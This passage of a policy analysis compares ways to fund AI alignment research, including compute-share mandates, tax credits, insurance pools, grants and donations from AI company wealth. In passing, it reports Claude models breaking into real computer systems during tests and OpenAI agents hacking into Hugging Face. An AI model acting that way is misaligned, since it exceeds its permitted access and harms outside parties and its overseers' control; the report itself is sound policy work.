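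One proposal would have companies log every computing job they run, with its owner, chips, code and data. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, and an independent auditor would check the result. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research. The random sample is a good idea because it takes little work, and any scientist could read the descriptions and complain if a project seemed misclassified.

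Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would hold up under serious pressure. One of their main worries is capability work being misclassified as safety work, which can happen without deliberate lying. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed a 5% floor.

A mandatory safety share requires a line between safety and capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues for a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to escape it. It prefers counting some harmless work as capability research to letting real capability work through, and notes that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. That preference suits the paper's goal of limiting capability research. Under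 a safety floor, however, a strict definition would exclude interpretability research, because it serves both safety and capability. Companies would then do less of it and more of whatever clearly counted, even if that was less useful.

Anthropic uses a strict method to count its safety work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that the company's 6% estimate of its safety share counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Another company could count the same projects as safety and report a much higher figure. A law would have to impose one method on all companies for the percentages to be meaningful.

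### Counting compute or counting money

OpenAI promised compute, while Bengio and colleagues asked for a share of budgets. The choice affects what researchers end up doing.

Compute is easier to check than spending. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips sit in known buildings, and computers can record what runs on them. Accountants check a company's books, but ordinary accounts don't separate safety research from other research. A company could also inflate its reported safety spending by overcharging its own safety team for compute. If it billed compute at twice the real cost, a team whose budget went mostly to compute would appear to cost almost twice as much.

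However, compute is a poor measure of effort. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic had warned that safety research's share of compute understates the work, because such research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A hundred theorists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year and add almost nothing to that share. A company that ran a $100 million experiment and then needlessly repeated it four times would get credit for $500 million.

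A compute floor therefore pushes companies towards research that uses a lot of chips. Some of that research is valuable, such as retraining a model several ways to see which version deceives people less. But a company under pressure to reach 25% would find it easier to make its experiments bigger than to think of better ones. Letting salaries count towards the floor would reduce the problem, with a dollar of salary counting the same as a dollar of compute valued at cost. Auditors would then have to check job titles as well as chip use.

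A compute floor also needs rules about which chips count. A company could give its oldest chips to the safety team and count their hours as equal to hours on newer chips. Dean and Larsen deal with this by converting every chip into a common unit. They also list among their main worries that a company could rent compute elsewhere and leave it out of the total.

### When a minimum pulls companies down

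India has tried a spending mandate on a large scale, though for a different purpose. Since 2014, its Companies Act has required large companies to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. At first, companies that fell short only had to explain why. Later amendments required them to hand over the unspent money.

The economists Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna compared companies' spending before and after the rule took effect. Companies that had spent less than 2% increased their spending, but large companies that had spent more than 2% cut back. One plausible reason is that generous spending had made these companies look good, and it stood out less once the law made others spend too.

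The same thing could happen with AI safety. Suppose three companies of equal size spend 10%, 4% and 1% of their research compute on safety, and a law sets a floor of 5%. If the first company cuts back to the floor and the others rise to it, the total stays the same, but the law has moved safety research from the company that cared most about it to companies that cared less. Anthropic, by its own estimate of 6%, would be just above this floor.

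The legislature could forbid companies to reduce their existing share, but that would punish those that started early, and others would keep their shares low until the law passed. A high floor such as 25% of compute would leave no room for cuts, since no company is known to spend close to that much on safety. The risk of cuts is greatest during the AI Futures Project's trial at 5%, so the trial should be short, or the regulator should make clear from the start that 5% is temporary.

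Basing the requirement on profit, as India does, would be a mistake for AI. A company that spends everything it earns on new data centres makes no profit, so it would owe nothing in the years when it was expanding fastest. Compute and research budgets, by contrast, rise as a company expands.

### Quality, and who gets to read the results

A company can meet any floor with bad research. The example company above would need about six times as much safety compute to get from 4% to 25%, and it could not hire six times as many good safety researchers in a year. It might hire some away from nonprofits and universities, but that would not increase the total number of safety researchers in the world. It could also give the compute to AI agents, but people who can review the agents' work are also scarce. Raising the floor by a few percentage points a year would waste less, if there were time to phase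 it in.

A spending floor alone also doesn't make research public. A company could keep its results secret and still satisfy most definitions of safety spending, but this would not make other developers any safer. Finke reports in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish than researchers elsewhere. This is second-hand, but it fits the incentives, since a paper on how a company's model misbehaves can embarrass the company and help its rivals.

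Companies' publications are also a bad guide to the research they do. Finke had an AI model classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from their titles and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters pointed out that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear on a separate website, and that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. A company could also raise its published safety share just by publishing less of everything else, so a regulator needs to see the logs.

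Even a strong duty to publish would meet real objections. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's study of its research for fear of helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. The auditors of a safety floor should have at least that right, so that readers know when a missing detail matters.

Anthropic has begun giving METR staff access that could grow into outside checking of this kind. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor figures such as its compute shares. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw from it, but a law could build on the experience.

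Donating compute avoids the secrecy and lets people outside the company choose the projects. But it doesn't give them access to the company's unreleased models, and the company still picks who receives the donation. A nonprofit that depends on one company for $50 million of compute a year will hesitate to publish something that makes that company look careless. Companies could instead contribute compute to a common pool, with an independent panel to allocate it. The mandate would then be close to a levy paid in compute, and the panel, like any other grantmaker, would have trouble finding enough good people to use it.

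## Tax credits, fines and insurance rules

A mandated safety share fixes how much a company must spend on safety. A government can instead change how much safety work or failures cost the company, and let it choose how much to spend. How well this works depends on what the company would have done anyway.

### What business customers already pay for

Tsoy's model has one AI provider and several competing business customers. Suppose the customers are travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies lose business when this happens. The provider does not, but it still has a reason to prevent the bad advice, because an agency will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Each agency can also train the model further for safety with its own data.

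The provider may do too little training because it pays for the training first and then bargains over fees with one agency at a time. Suppose the training costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of five agencies, or 15 in total. If the provider gets half of each agency's gain, it collects 7.5 and loses 2.5, so it won't do the training. The agencies would be better off if they all paid more, but no agency has a reason to do so alone.

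Competition among the agencies gives each one a reason to spend more on safety, because a safer chatbot takes business from rivals. But competition also shrinks each agency's sales, so an agency gains less from each improvement. The provider has more reason to do safety work when it has more customers, because one round of training improves the model for all of them. With enough customers, the provider may do so much safety work that the customers do none themselves.

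### Audits, fines and subsidies

Auditing the provider may not make the chatbots any safer. Suppose the provider's training brings them to 40 on a safety scale, and each agency's own training adds another 60. If auditors make the provider reach 70, each agency may add only 30, leaving the chatbots exactly as safe as before. The rule saves the agencies from repeating each other's work, but it improves safety only if it requires the provider to reach more than 100. Auditing the finished chatbots avoids this problem because a minimum of 120 would then apply to the combined result of the provider's and the agency's training.

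Fines and subsidies work through the agencies' own calculations. In the model, an agency that does its own training aims for a safety level of

S = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here b is the cost of accidents that training could prevent, λ is the price of training, and A measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs. β measures how fast accidents fall as training increases. If doubling the training halves the accidents, β is 1 and S grows with the square root of b/λ. A fine that doubles b then raises S by 41% and cuts accidents by 29%. A subsidy that pays half the price of training has exactly the same effect on safety, but someone else pays for it:

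| Rule | Effect on safety | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard, with audits | Rises if the minimum exceeds what the market would reach | The provider and its customers |
| Fines for accidents | Rises | The companies, through lower profits |
| Subsidy for safety training | Rises | Taxpayers |
| Moving existing liability from customers to the provider | No change | Customers, through higher fees |

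Very strict standards could also make customers give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. A government could recover part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that gain from it.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, investing in safety means collecting more training data, so the results concern applying known methods and provide little evidence about discovering new ones.

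### Eyal and Arbel's tax plan

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 paper by the law professors Eyal and Arbel, proposed using American research tax credits to promote AI safety. Companies would get credits for safety research, and buyers would get them for choosing safe AI. Companies that broke safety standards would pay escalating penalties, and the government would spend that money on independent safety research.

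The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to subsidise research on rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of approved drugs followed, but the act also gave each drug seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit was not solely responsible. Drug regulators can also check whether a drug works, which is much harder with an alignment method. According to a review on TaxProf Blog, Eyal and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending and refine them as the field matures.

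Arbel suggests giving buyers a tax credit of perhaps 10% on tokens from certified models. This could also influence foreign developers, much as Korean manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy credits. But if Americans spent $50 billion a year on certified AI, the credit would cost $5 billion, more than double what donors and governments may spend on AI safety in 2026. Much of that would go to people who would have bought the same model anyway. Certifiers would also have to test for properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment (where a model only appears to share its developers' aims), for which nobody has a reliable test.

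The penalties include tax surcharges for preventable risks and repayment of earlier credits after a serious failure. The threat of repayment is weak, because a company that had claimed $10 million in credits would have to repay only $10 million, however much damage it did. The threat would give the company another reason to hide the failure. Faivre and Cen stress that AI taxes need to match specific harms, but a surcharge on "preventable" risks would leave tax officials to decide what a company could have prevented.

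Penalties are also a bad source of research money. Like a levy meant to slow AI down, they raise little if they work. They raise a lot only after the failures they were meant to prevent, and a laboratory can't hire people for five years on income that depends on failures continuing.

### What an extra dollar of research costs

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that spend more on safety and security research than they did the year before. Companies would have to publish their findings and maintain a public safety policy, and the credit would expire after ten years. The advocacy group planned to push Republicans to include it in that year's budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025).

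Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on safety research, and a 25% credit leads it to spend $120 million. If the credit covers everything, the government gives up $30 million in tax to get $20 million of extra research:

(25% × $120 million) / $20 million = $1.50 per extra dollar

If the credit covers only the increase over last year, the government gives up $5 million, or 25 cents per extra dollar. The proposal's requirement to exceed last year's spending could fit either version, so the cost to the government would depend heavily on how Congress wrote the law.

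The second version is less of a bargain when a company is growing quickly, as AI companies are. Suppose the company would have doubled its safety research to $200 million anyway, and the credit raises this to $220 million. The increase over last year is now $120 million, so the credit costs $30 million, which is again $1.50 for each extra dollar of research.

A baseline that moves every year also weakens the incentive. An extra dollar this year earns the company 25 cents, but it raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the company 25 cents of next year's credit if its spending keeps growing. The company then gains only a year's use of the 25 cents. A better baseline would be the share of its research budget that the company spent on safety in some past year, multiplied by its current research budget. That would allow for growth, and the company couldn't change it by spending more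 today.

The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen (2000) reviewed the evidence on ordinary research tax credits and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to a dollar of extra research. The effect of a credit for safety research could be larger or smaller. A company that makes no profit gains nothing immediately from a credit that only reduces its tax bill, and some AI companies have made huge losses. Paying the credit in cash would let these companies benefit immediately.

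### Relabelled research

These calculations assume that companies report their research honestly. From 2008, China cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for qualifying high-tech companies whose research spending passed a set share of sales. The economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu studied companies' tax records in "Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China" (2021). Many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. Their other administrative costs dropped at the threshold, which suggested that they had relabelled ordinary expenses as research. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending.

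If a quarter of the reported increase in the first example were relabelled spending, the $30 million would buy only $15 million of extra research, at a cost of $2 per extra dollar of research. The result for AI safety could be worse, because it is harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell research from office expenses. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also let work on privacy, bias and collaboration between people and AI qualify, so a company could claim the credit without doing any alignment research.

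Arbel takes the problem seriously and proposes audits, but also argues that companies already have all the incentive they need to work on capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and could damage their reputations. This argument doesn't address relabeling, which requires no diversion. A company that reclassifies $100 million of existing work as safety research gains $25 million by doing some paperwork.

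Requiring publication would help here, as it would with a mandated safety share. Without such checks, the credit could become a general subsidy for AI development.

### An insurer that pays for research

Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes when it harms someone, so it can make the company careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that the right kind of compulsory insurance would more than make up for this, partly by paying for shared safety research. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in the conclusion but did not fund the work.

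Suppose the earlier project, which costs 100, would cut the damages each of five companies expects to pay by 30. No company will fund it alone, but an insurer that covers all five expects to save 150 in claims, so it can pay for the project and gain 50. If the companies own the insurer, making it a mutual, they get that gain back through lower premiums. If a pool of ordinary insurers provides the cover, the insurers keep the gain until premiums fall. Because the insurance is compulsory, no company can stay out and let the others pay.

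Insurance can also deal with harm to the public. The study that cost 100 was worth 75 to the companies and 40 to everyone else. If all of these benefits were damages that the companies would otherwise owe, the insurer would fund the study because it would save 115 in claims.

Insurers have supported safety research before. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars survive crashes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body that inspects plants and conducts research, and an operator must join it to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer. The operators' existing liability insurance from ordinary insurers had not prevented the accident, which is one reason to prefer a mutual.

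One of Trout's conditions is that a single insurer should cover nearly the whole industry. Otherwise, a rival could wait until that insurer had made its customers safer and then offer them cheaper policies. Trout also wants the law to require the few frontier companies to buy cover of about $2 billion or more for named catastrophes. If those companies failed to form a mutual insurer, the government would make insurers form a pool. Trout would also ban companies from using "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because a captive gains nothing when another company becomes safer and so has no reason to fund shared research.

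Companies should also be liable for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, courts largely compare a company's precautions with those of its industry. A better safety technique could raise the standard that all of a single insurer's customers have to meet, so the insurer might save money by not developing it. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites evidence that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information.

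Even a well-designed scheme might not raise much money for research. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that premiums for policies of a few hundred million dollars would be 6–10% of the amount covered. At the same rate, policies of $2 billion each for five companies would cost a total of $600 million to $1 billion a year, though a mutual would probably charge less. Most of that money would have to stay available for claims. If 5% went to research, it would provide $30–50 million a year.

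Trout expects the insurer to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous abilities and possibly interpretability. It would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that were unrelated to its customers' existing products.

### Losses too large to insure

Insurers have no claims data on AI catastrophes, so they can hardly calculate which company is more dangerous. Trout replies that they can still refuse to cover a company until it adopts particular protections. Even crude premiums that rise with the size of a company's operations would make it pay something now towards future disasters. Insurers have a decent record with known dangers that are hard to measure, such as nuclear accidents, but they did badly with dangers they had not thought about, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

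This is a fair answer to the lack of data, but it doesn't solve the problem of losses too large to insure. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. Suppose a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but an insurer that would pay at most $20 billion expects to lose only $20 million. Research that cut the probability by a tenth would be worth $100 million a year to society and $2 million to the insurer. An insurer's expected losses also leave out human extinction, since nobody would be alive to file a claim.

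A government could cover losses above the limit, charge companies premiums and spend some of that money on research. But it would have to price the risk itself. American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism have instead charged roughly flat rates, and a flat charge on AI companies would amount to a levy.

### Which failures these tools reach

Subsidies and fines can most easily reduce the failures that customers notice, such as made-up facts and bad advice, because companies already want to fix them. But the case for public money is weakest for these failures.

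Some AI accidents mainly hurt people who aren't the company's customers, as when Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Customers may not care much about these accidents, but victims can sue, so fines and insurance can give companies a reason to prevent them. This requires someone to discover the accident and trace it to the right company.

No customer pays today for research on whether future models could hide dangerous aims, and the risk it studies may never lead to an insurance claim. A tax credit for research can fund this work before anything goes wrong, but it would also fund work on chatbot privacy. Companies would usually prefer the privacy work, because their customers would pay for it too.

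## Grants from governments, foundations and companies

A grant lets the funder choose the project, whereas a tax credit leaves that choice to the company claiming it. Grants can therefore pay for research that has no customer and may never prevent an insurance claim. The main difficulty is choosing well, because the money available for alignment research has recently grown much faster than the number of people who can judge where it should go.

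### From a call to a result

A grant programme usually starts with a call that describes what the funder wants to pay for. Applicants send short proposals, and reviewers reject most of them. The remaining applicants write full plans with budgets, and outside experts assess them. The funder picks the winners, agrees terms, pays in instalments and checks in with the researchers periodically.

Asking for short proposals first saves applicants a lot of work. Suppose a short proposal takes three days to write and a full one takes 15. If 800 teams apply and 100 reach the second stage, they spend a total of 3,900 working days, or about 17 years of one person's work. If all 800 had to write full proposals, they would spend about 52 years.

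*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that AI safety grantmakers rarely calculate cost-effectiveness. They rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. Because applicants may exaggerate, grantmakers also talk to people who have worked with them. They may fund only part of a project, or promise more money if the team reaches a milestone. Many also look for gaps in the field and recruit someone to fill them, which takes far more time than reading applications.

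### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the first backers. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders joined later and helped bring the total to £27 million.

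The 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. They then helped the 101 finalists improve their plans and budgets, which probably mattered most to newcomers to the field. About one applicant in 13 won a grant, and the average grant was about £450,000.

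One winner is LawZero, a nonprofit building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Another team, which includes economists from Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A third team, at Stanford, is working on the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's procedures produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict what kind of model they will get. The Stanford procedure should be more predictable, which might let developers steer training towards aligned models.

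Grants are best suited to work like the Stanford idea, because no funder could have written prize rules for it before somebody had it. But the team will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, which would help anyone building a more capable model. The programme's five criteria don't include the risk of helping such work, though reviewers may have considered it anyway.

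LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, was also on the Alignment Project's advisory board at its launch. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals, so his role did not necessarily affect the decision. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and funders should publish their rules for handling them.

When the AI Security Institute announced the winners, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. The institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This is a problem for anyone who had planned to reapply, and a university group can't hire people for five years based on one round of grants.

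It also leaves 41 finalists without a grant, although the programme has already assessed them in detail. Funding all of them at the average size would cost about £18 million. Some presumably lost for good reasons, but another donor could fund the best of the others with very little new reviewing. OpenAI describes its own contribution similarly, as money for more projects that had already passed review.

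### $160 million for one nonprofit

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, according to Pirate Wires (2026). This single grant was more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project fund. Geoffrey Irving, who was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project, leads Resolution.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on "hiring success and compute needs". Resolution wants to bring theorists and experimenters together in large teams and have AI models do part of the theoretical work. It plans no large training runs. It will give a small part of the money to researchers elsewhere.

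Those conditions are about what Resolution needs rather than what it discovers. That seems right, since nobody has a reliable test for progress in alignment theory. But rewarding successful hiring could encourage Resolution to hire too quickly or to take people from other safety groups.

The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving now usually requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a grant, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Few legislatures could move this fast. But if those two people misjudge a team, nobody else may catch the mistake, and a mistake about Resolution would cost more than funding 60 ordinary projects.

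### Nvidia's offer of compute

Companies can give compute instead of money. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia offered $250 million of compute over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents (Dina, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, 2026). Each year's compute, at $50 million, would be worth more than the whole Alignment Project fund. Most of the compute would go to the wider British safety community and some to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

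None of it was under contract at the time. Nvidia still had to choose the cloud providers and agree on the technical design and commercial terms. Nvidia's cloud partners would supply the compute on Nvidia chips, and the research would use Nvidia's software for running agents. Nvidia itself valued the compute at $250 million. If its partners charge twice what the compute costs them, the gift is worth only half that to a researcher who could rent elsewhere at cost.

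The planned work covers secure agents, the security of open models and protection against threats. This work is useful, but much of it is about keeping attackers out rather than finding out whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Free compute also can't be used to pay salaries, so a university group with $1 million of it and nobody to run the experiments still needs a grant.

### Too few grantmakers

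Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Donors expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend the grants. That is about $31 million to $62 million per person.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) tried to recruit grantmakers for Coefficient Giving. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually isn't granted for another year. Coefficient had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied.

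In the earlier example with made-up dates for the handover of AI research to AI, a one-year delay cut a project's chance of finishing in time from 80% to 60%. The same delay would therefore reduce the expected value of $30 million of grants by a quarter, or $7.5 million, which is many times a grantmaker's salary. But a careless grantmaker could easily do more damage than that, so Coefficient has good reason to be selective.

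The blogger Scott Alexander was unconvinced. He named five established organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which temporarily hires people to investigate groups like these and distributes millions of dollars within a month or two. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

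Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Finding a founder for a missing project also takes much longer than answering an application. This explains the shortage of new projects fairly well, but it is less convincing as a reason why good groups are stuck in the queue, since a top-up for a group Coefficient already knows shouldn't take weeks of work.

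The shortage also affects who can get a grant. Coefficient closed one of its open calls so that staff could spend more time designing projects and recruiting founders. That may well produce better projects, but grantmakers can't recruit someone they have never heard of. A mathematician in Nairobi with a good idea has a better chance with an open call like the Alignment Project's, which at least promises that somebody will read the proposal. (Other people want to get around the shortage with prizes, which don't require anyone to pick the winners in advance.)

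New donors could make the queue longer. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend the money in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving the money to an organisation like Coefficient lets them do all three, but leaves its small staff with even more to spend.

### How much AI wealth will reach research

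Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable assets, as Smith reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). If donors spent 10% of this a year, they would give $37 billion, 20 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But that money would have to cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare.

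The estimate depends first on what the companies are worth. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) put each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion, based on a company value of $183 billion, which made the pledges worth about $21 billion. By October, Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, was considering a value of $2 trillion. At that value, the pledges would be worth about $226 billion if the founders' stakes stayed the same. The forecast could shrink as well as grow, since it rose elevenfold in nine months. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion in new giving over several years, but this does little to confirm the forecast if it relies on the same share prices.

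The 10% is even more doubtful. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich points out that wealthy people in earlier booms gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year. American private foundations must pay out 5%. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged to give $1 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 1% of its $130 billion stake in the company. Here is what these rates would mean for Ransohoff's $370 billion:

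| Share of assets given each year | Giving to all causes | If 5% of it went to alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $280 million |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $930 million |
| 10% | $37 billion | $1.85 billion |

The 5% for alignment research is a guess, and if the companies lost half their value, every figure would halve. The bottom row would roughly double AI safety donations, while the top row would hardly change them. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks 10% is "not a crazy assumption" but calls both the value and the speed highly uncertain. Reich adds that these donors might give faster than earlier ones, because if they believe AI will transform the world within ten years, they have little reason to save their money.

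Some of the money will probably wait in donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into such an account, takes the tax deduction immediately and can take as long as they like to decide which charities should get the money. These accounts hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026). That rate is much higher than the foundation minimum, but Reich objects that some people leave their accounts untouched for decades, which the average doesn't show. A donation that arrives in 2040 may be worth nothing to research with a deadline.

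Anthropic also plans a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares, which would be worth $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion. But Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help with AI's effects on jobs. The fund may therefore provide little money for independent alignment research.

### When the money comes from the companies under study

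In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger says that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.

Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025. Anthropic's newly rich staff may soon add much more. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices.

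Research that depends on grants can lose its funding suddenly. This happened in AI safety in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the FTX Future Fund collapsed. The fund had been making large grants, and some researchers never got the money they had expected. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares early and paying for several years of work at once.

The other danger is that a donor with a stake in an AI company loses money when research hurts the company. If a study of OpenAI's models lowered the company's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall by $1.3 billion, more than the foundation has pledged to give in 2026. Even if the foundation is honest, a researcher hoping to have a grant renewed may see this conflict and choose a topic less likely to lower the company's value.

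Independent selection removes the most obvious problem. OpenAI put its money into the Alignment Project's common pool and says it has no influence on which projects win grants. Having several funders also helps. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, could probably survive losing one of its funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the group raised more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

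These replies are good but incomplete. A company with no say over individual projects can still decline to contribute to the next round. Ten donors who all hold Anthropic shares are in effect one source of income, because a fall in the share price would make them all poorer at once. The best protection is some money from outside the industry, which in practice means governments or older fortunes.

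Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, proposed a large government-backed fund. Eleven countries with a combined GDP of about $60 trillion would each contribute an amount equal to 1% of their public research budgets. If they spend 3% of GDP on research and governments pay for a fifth of that, the fund would get

1% × 20% × 3% × $60 trillion = $3.6 billion a year

Fox called this almost a tenfold increase in world spending on alignment research. Spending has since grown, and the same amount would be less than double the $2 billion that donors and governments may spend on AI safety in 2026. However, the funding Fox described would not disappear if AI shares crashed.

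### Evidence from medicine and defence

Funders favour fields that are already doing well, which makes it hard to tell whether grants cause more research. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by studying the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of American medical research. Expert panels rank the applications within each area of science, and the NIH uses those rankings to fund work on different diseases. Because of quirks in these rules, some areas got more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The economists traced grants to later patents by drug and biotechnology companies and compared patenting across the areas.

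An extra $10 million of NIH money led to a net 2.3 additional private patents. The first version of the study put the number at 3.1, according to NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015). On either estimate, public grants added to companies' inventions rather than replacing them.

Drug companies build on NIH research because they can sell the resulting drugs. AI companies can profit in this way from only some alignment research, and patents would be a poor measure of the rest. So the study is encouraging about grants in general, but we can't use it to estimate what $10 million of alignment research would achieve.

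*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found, using American survey data on pay, that government research spending significantly raised scientists' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defence. The number of scientists can't grow quickly, so part of any extra money goes into higher pay for people already doing research. Goolsbee concluded that ordinary estimates of how well research policy works may be 30–50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay more for scientists, so they did less research of their own.

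Suppose a field has 500 researchers at $200,000 each, and its funding rises from $100 million to $150 million. If only 100 more people are available to hire, average pay rises to $250,000. Hiring them at the old rate would have cost $20 million, so the other $30 million goes to higher pay.

Alignment research looks vulnerable to this because it is short of experienced people. Resolution says it pays much more than nonprofits and universities do. Irving's move from the AI Security Institute shows how new money can shift a researcher from one safety organisation to another. Berger says government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and generous private grants will not make that easier.

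But alignment research differs from defence physics in the 1990s in two ways. Part of an alignment grant can go to compute and AI agents instead of salaries. And if higher pay draws someone away from capability research at a frontier company, the loss to private research, which Goolsbee counted as a drawback, may be a benefit.

### What would have happened without the grant

Grants can also pay for work that would have gone ahead anyway. Suppose a funder gives out $10 million, and 30% of it goes to work that others would have funded. If 30% of the remaining $7 million goes to higher pay for the same people, the grants buy $4.9 million of additional research, at a cost of about $2 for each extra dollar of research. A tax credit could do as well or better on that measure.

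Additionality is probably highest when a grantmaker moves early. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower. Additionality is likely to be lower for a famous professor who already has three other funders. But a grantmaker who looks only for projects that nobody else will fund may end up with weak ones, because other funders may have had good reasons to say no.

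Funders could do much better at measuring whether their grants produce research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In two years, the Alignment Project could ask its 41 unsuccessful finalists whether they did the work anyway, and compare their results with those of the lowest-ranked winners. The comparison would be rough because there are so few projects. A larger programme could get a more reliable answer by drawing lots among the proposals its reviewers can't rank, which would also save the reviewers some time.

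## Public research institutes

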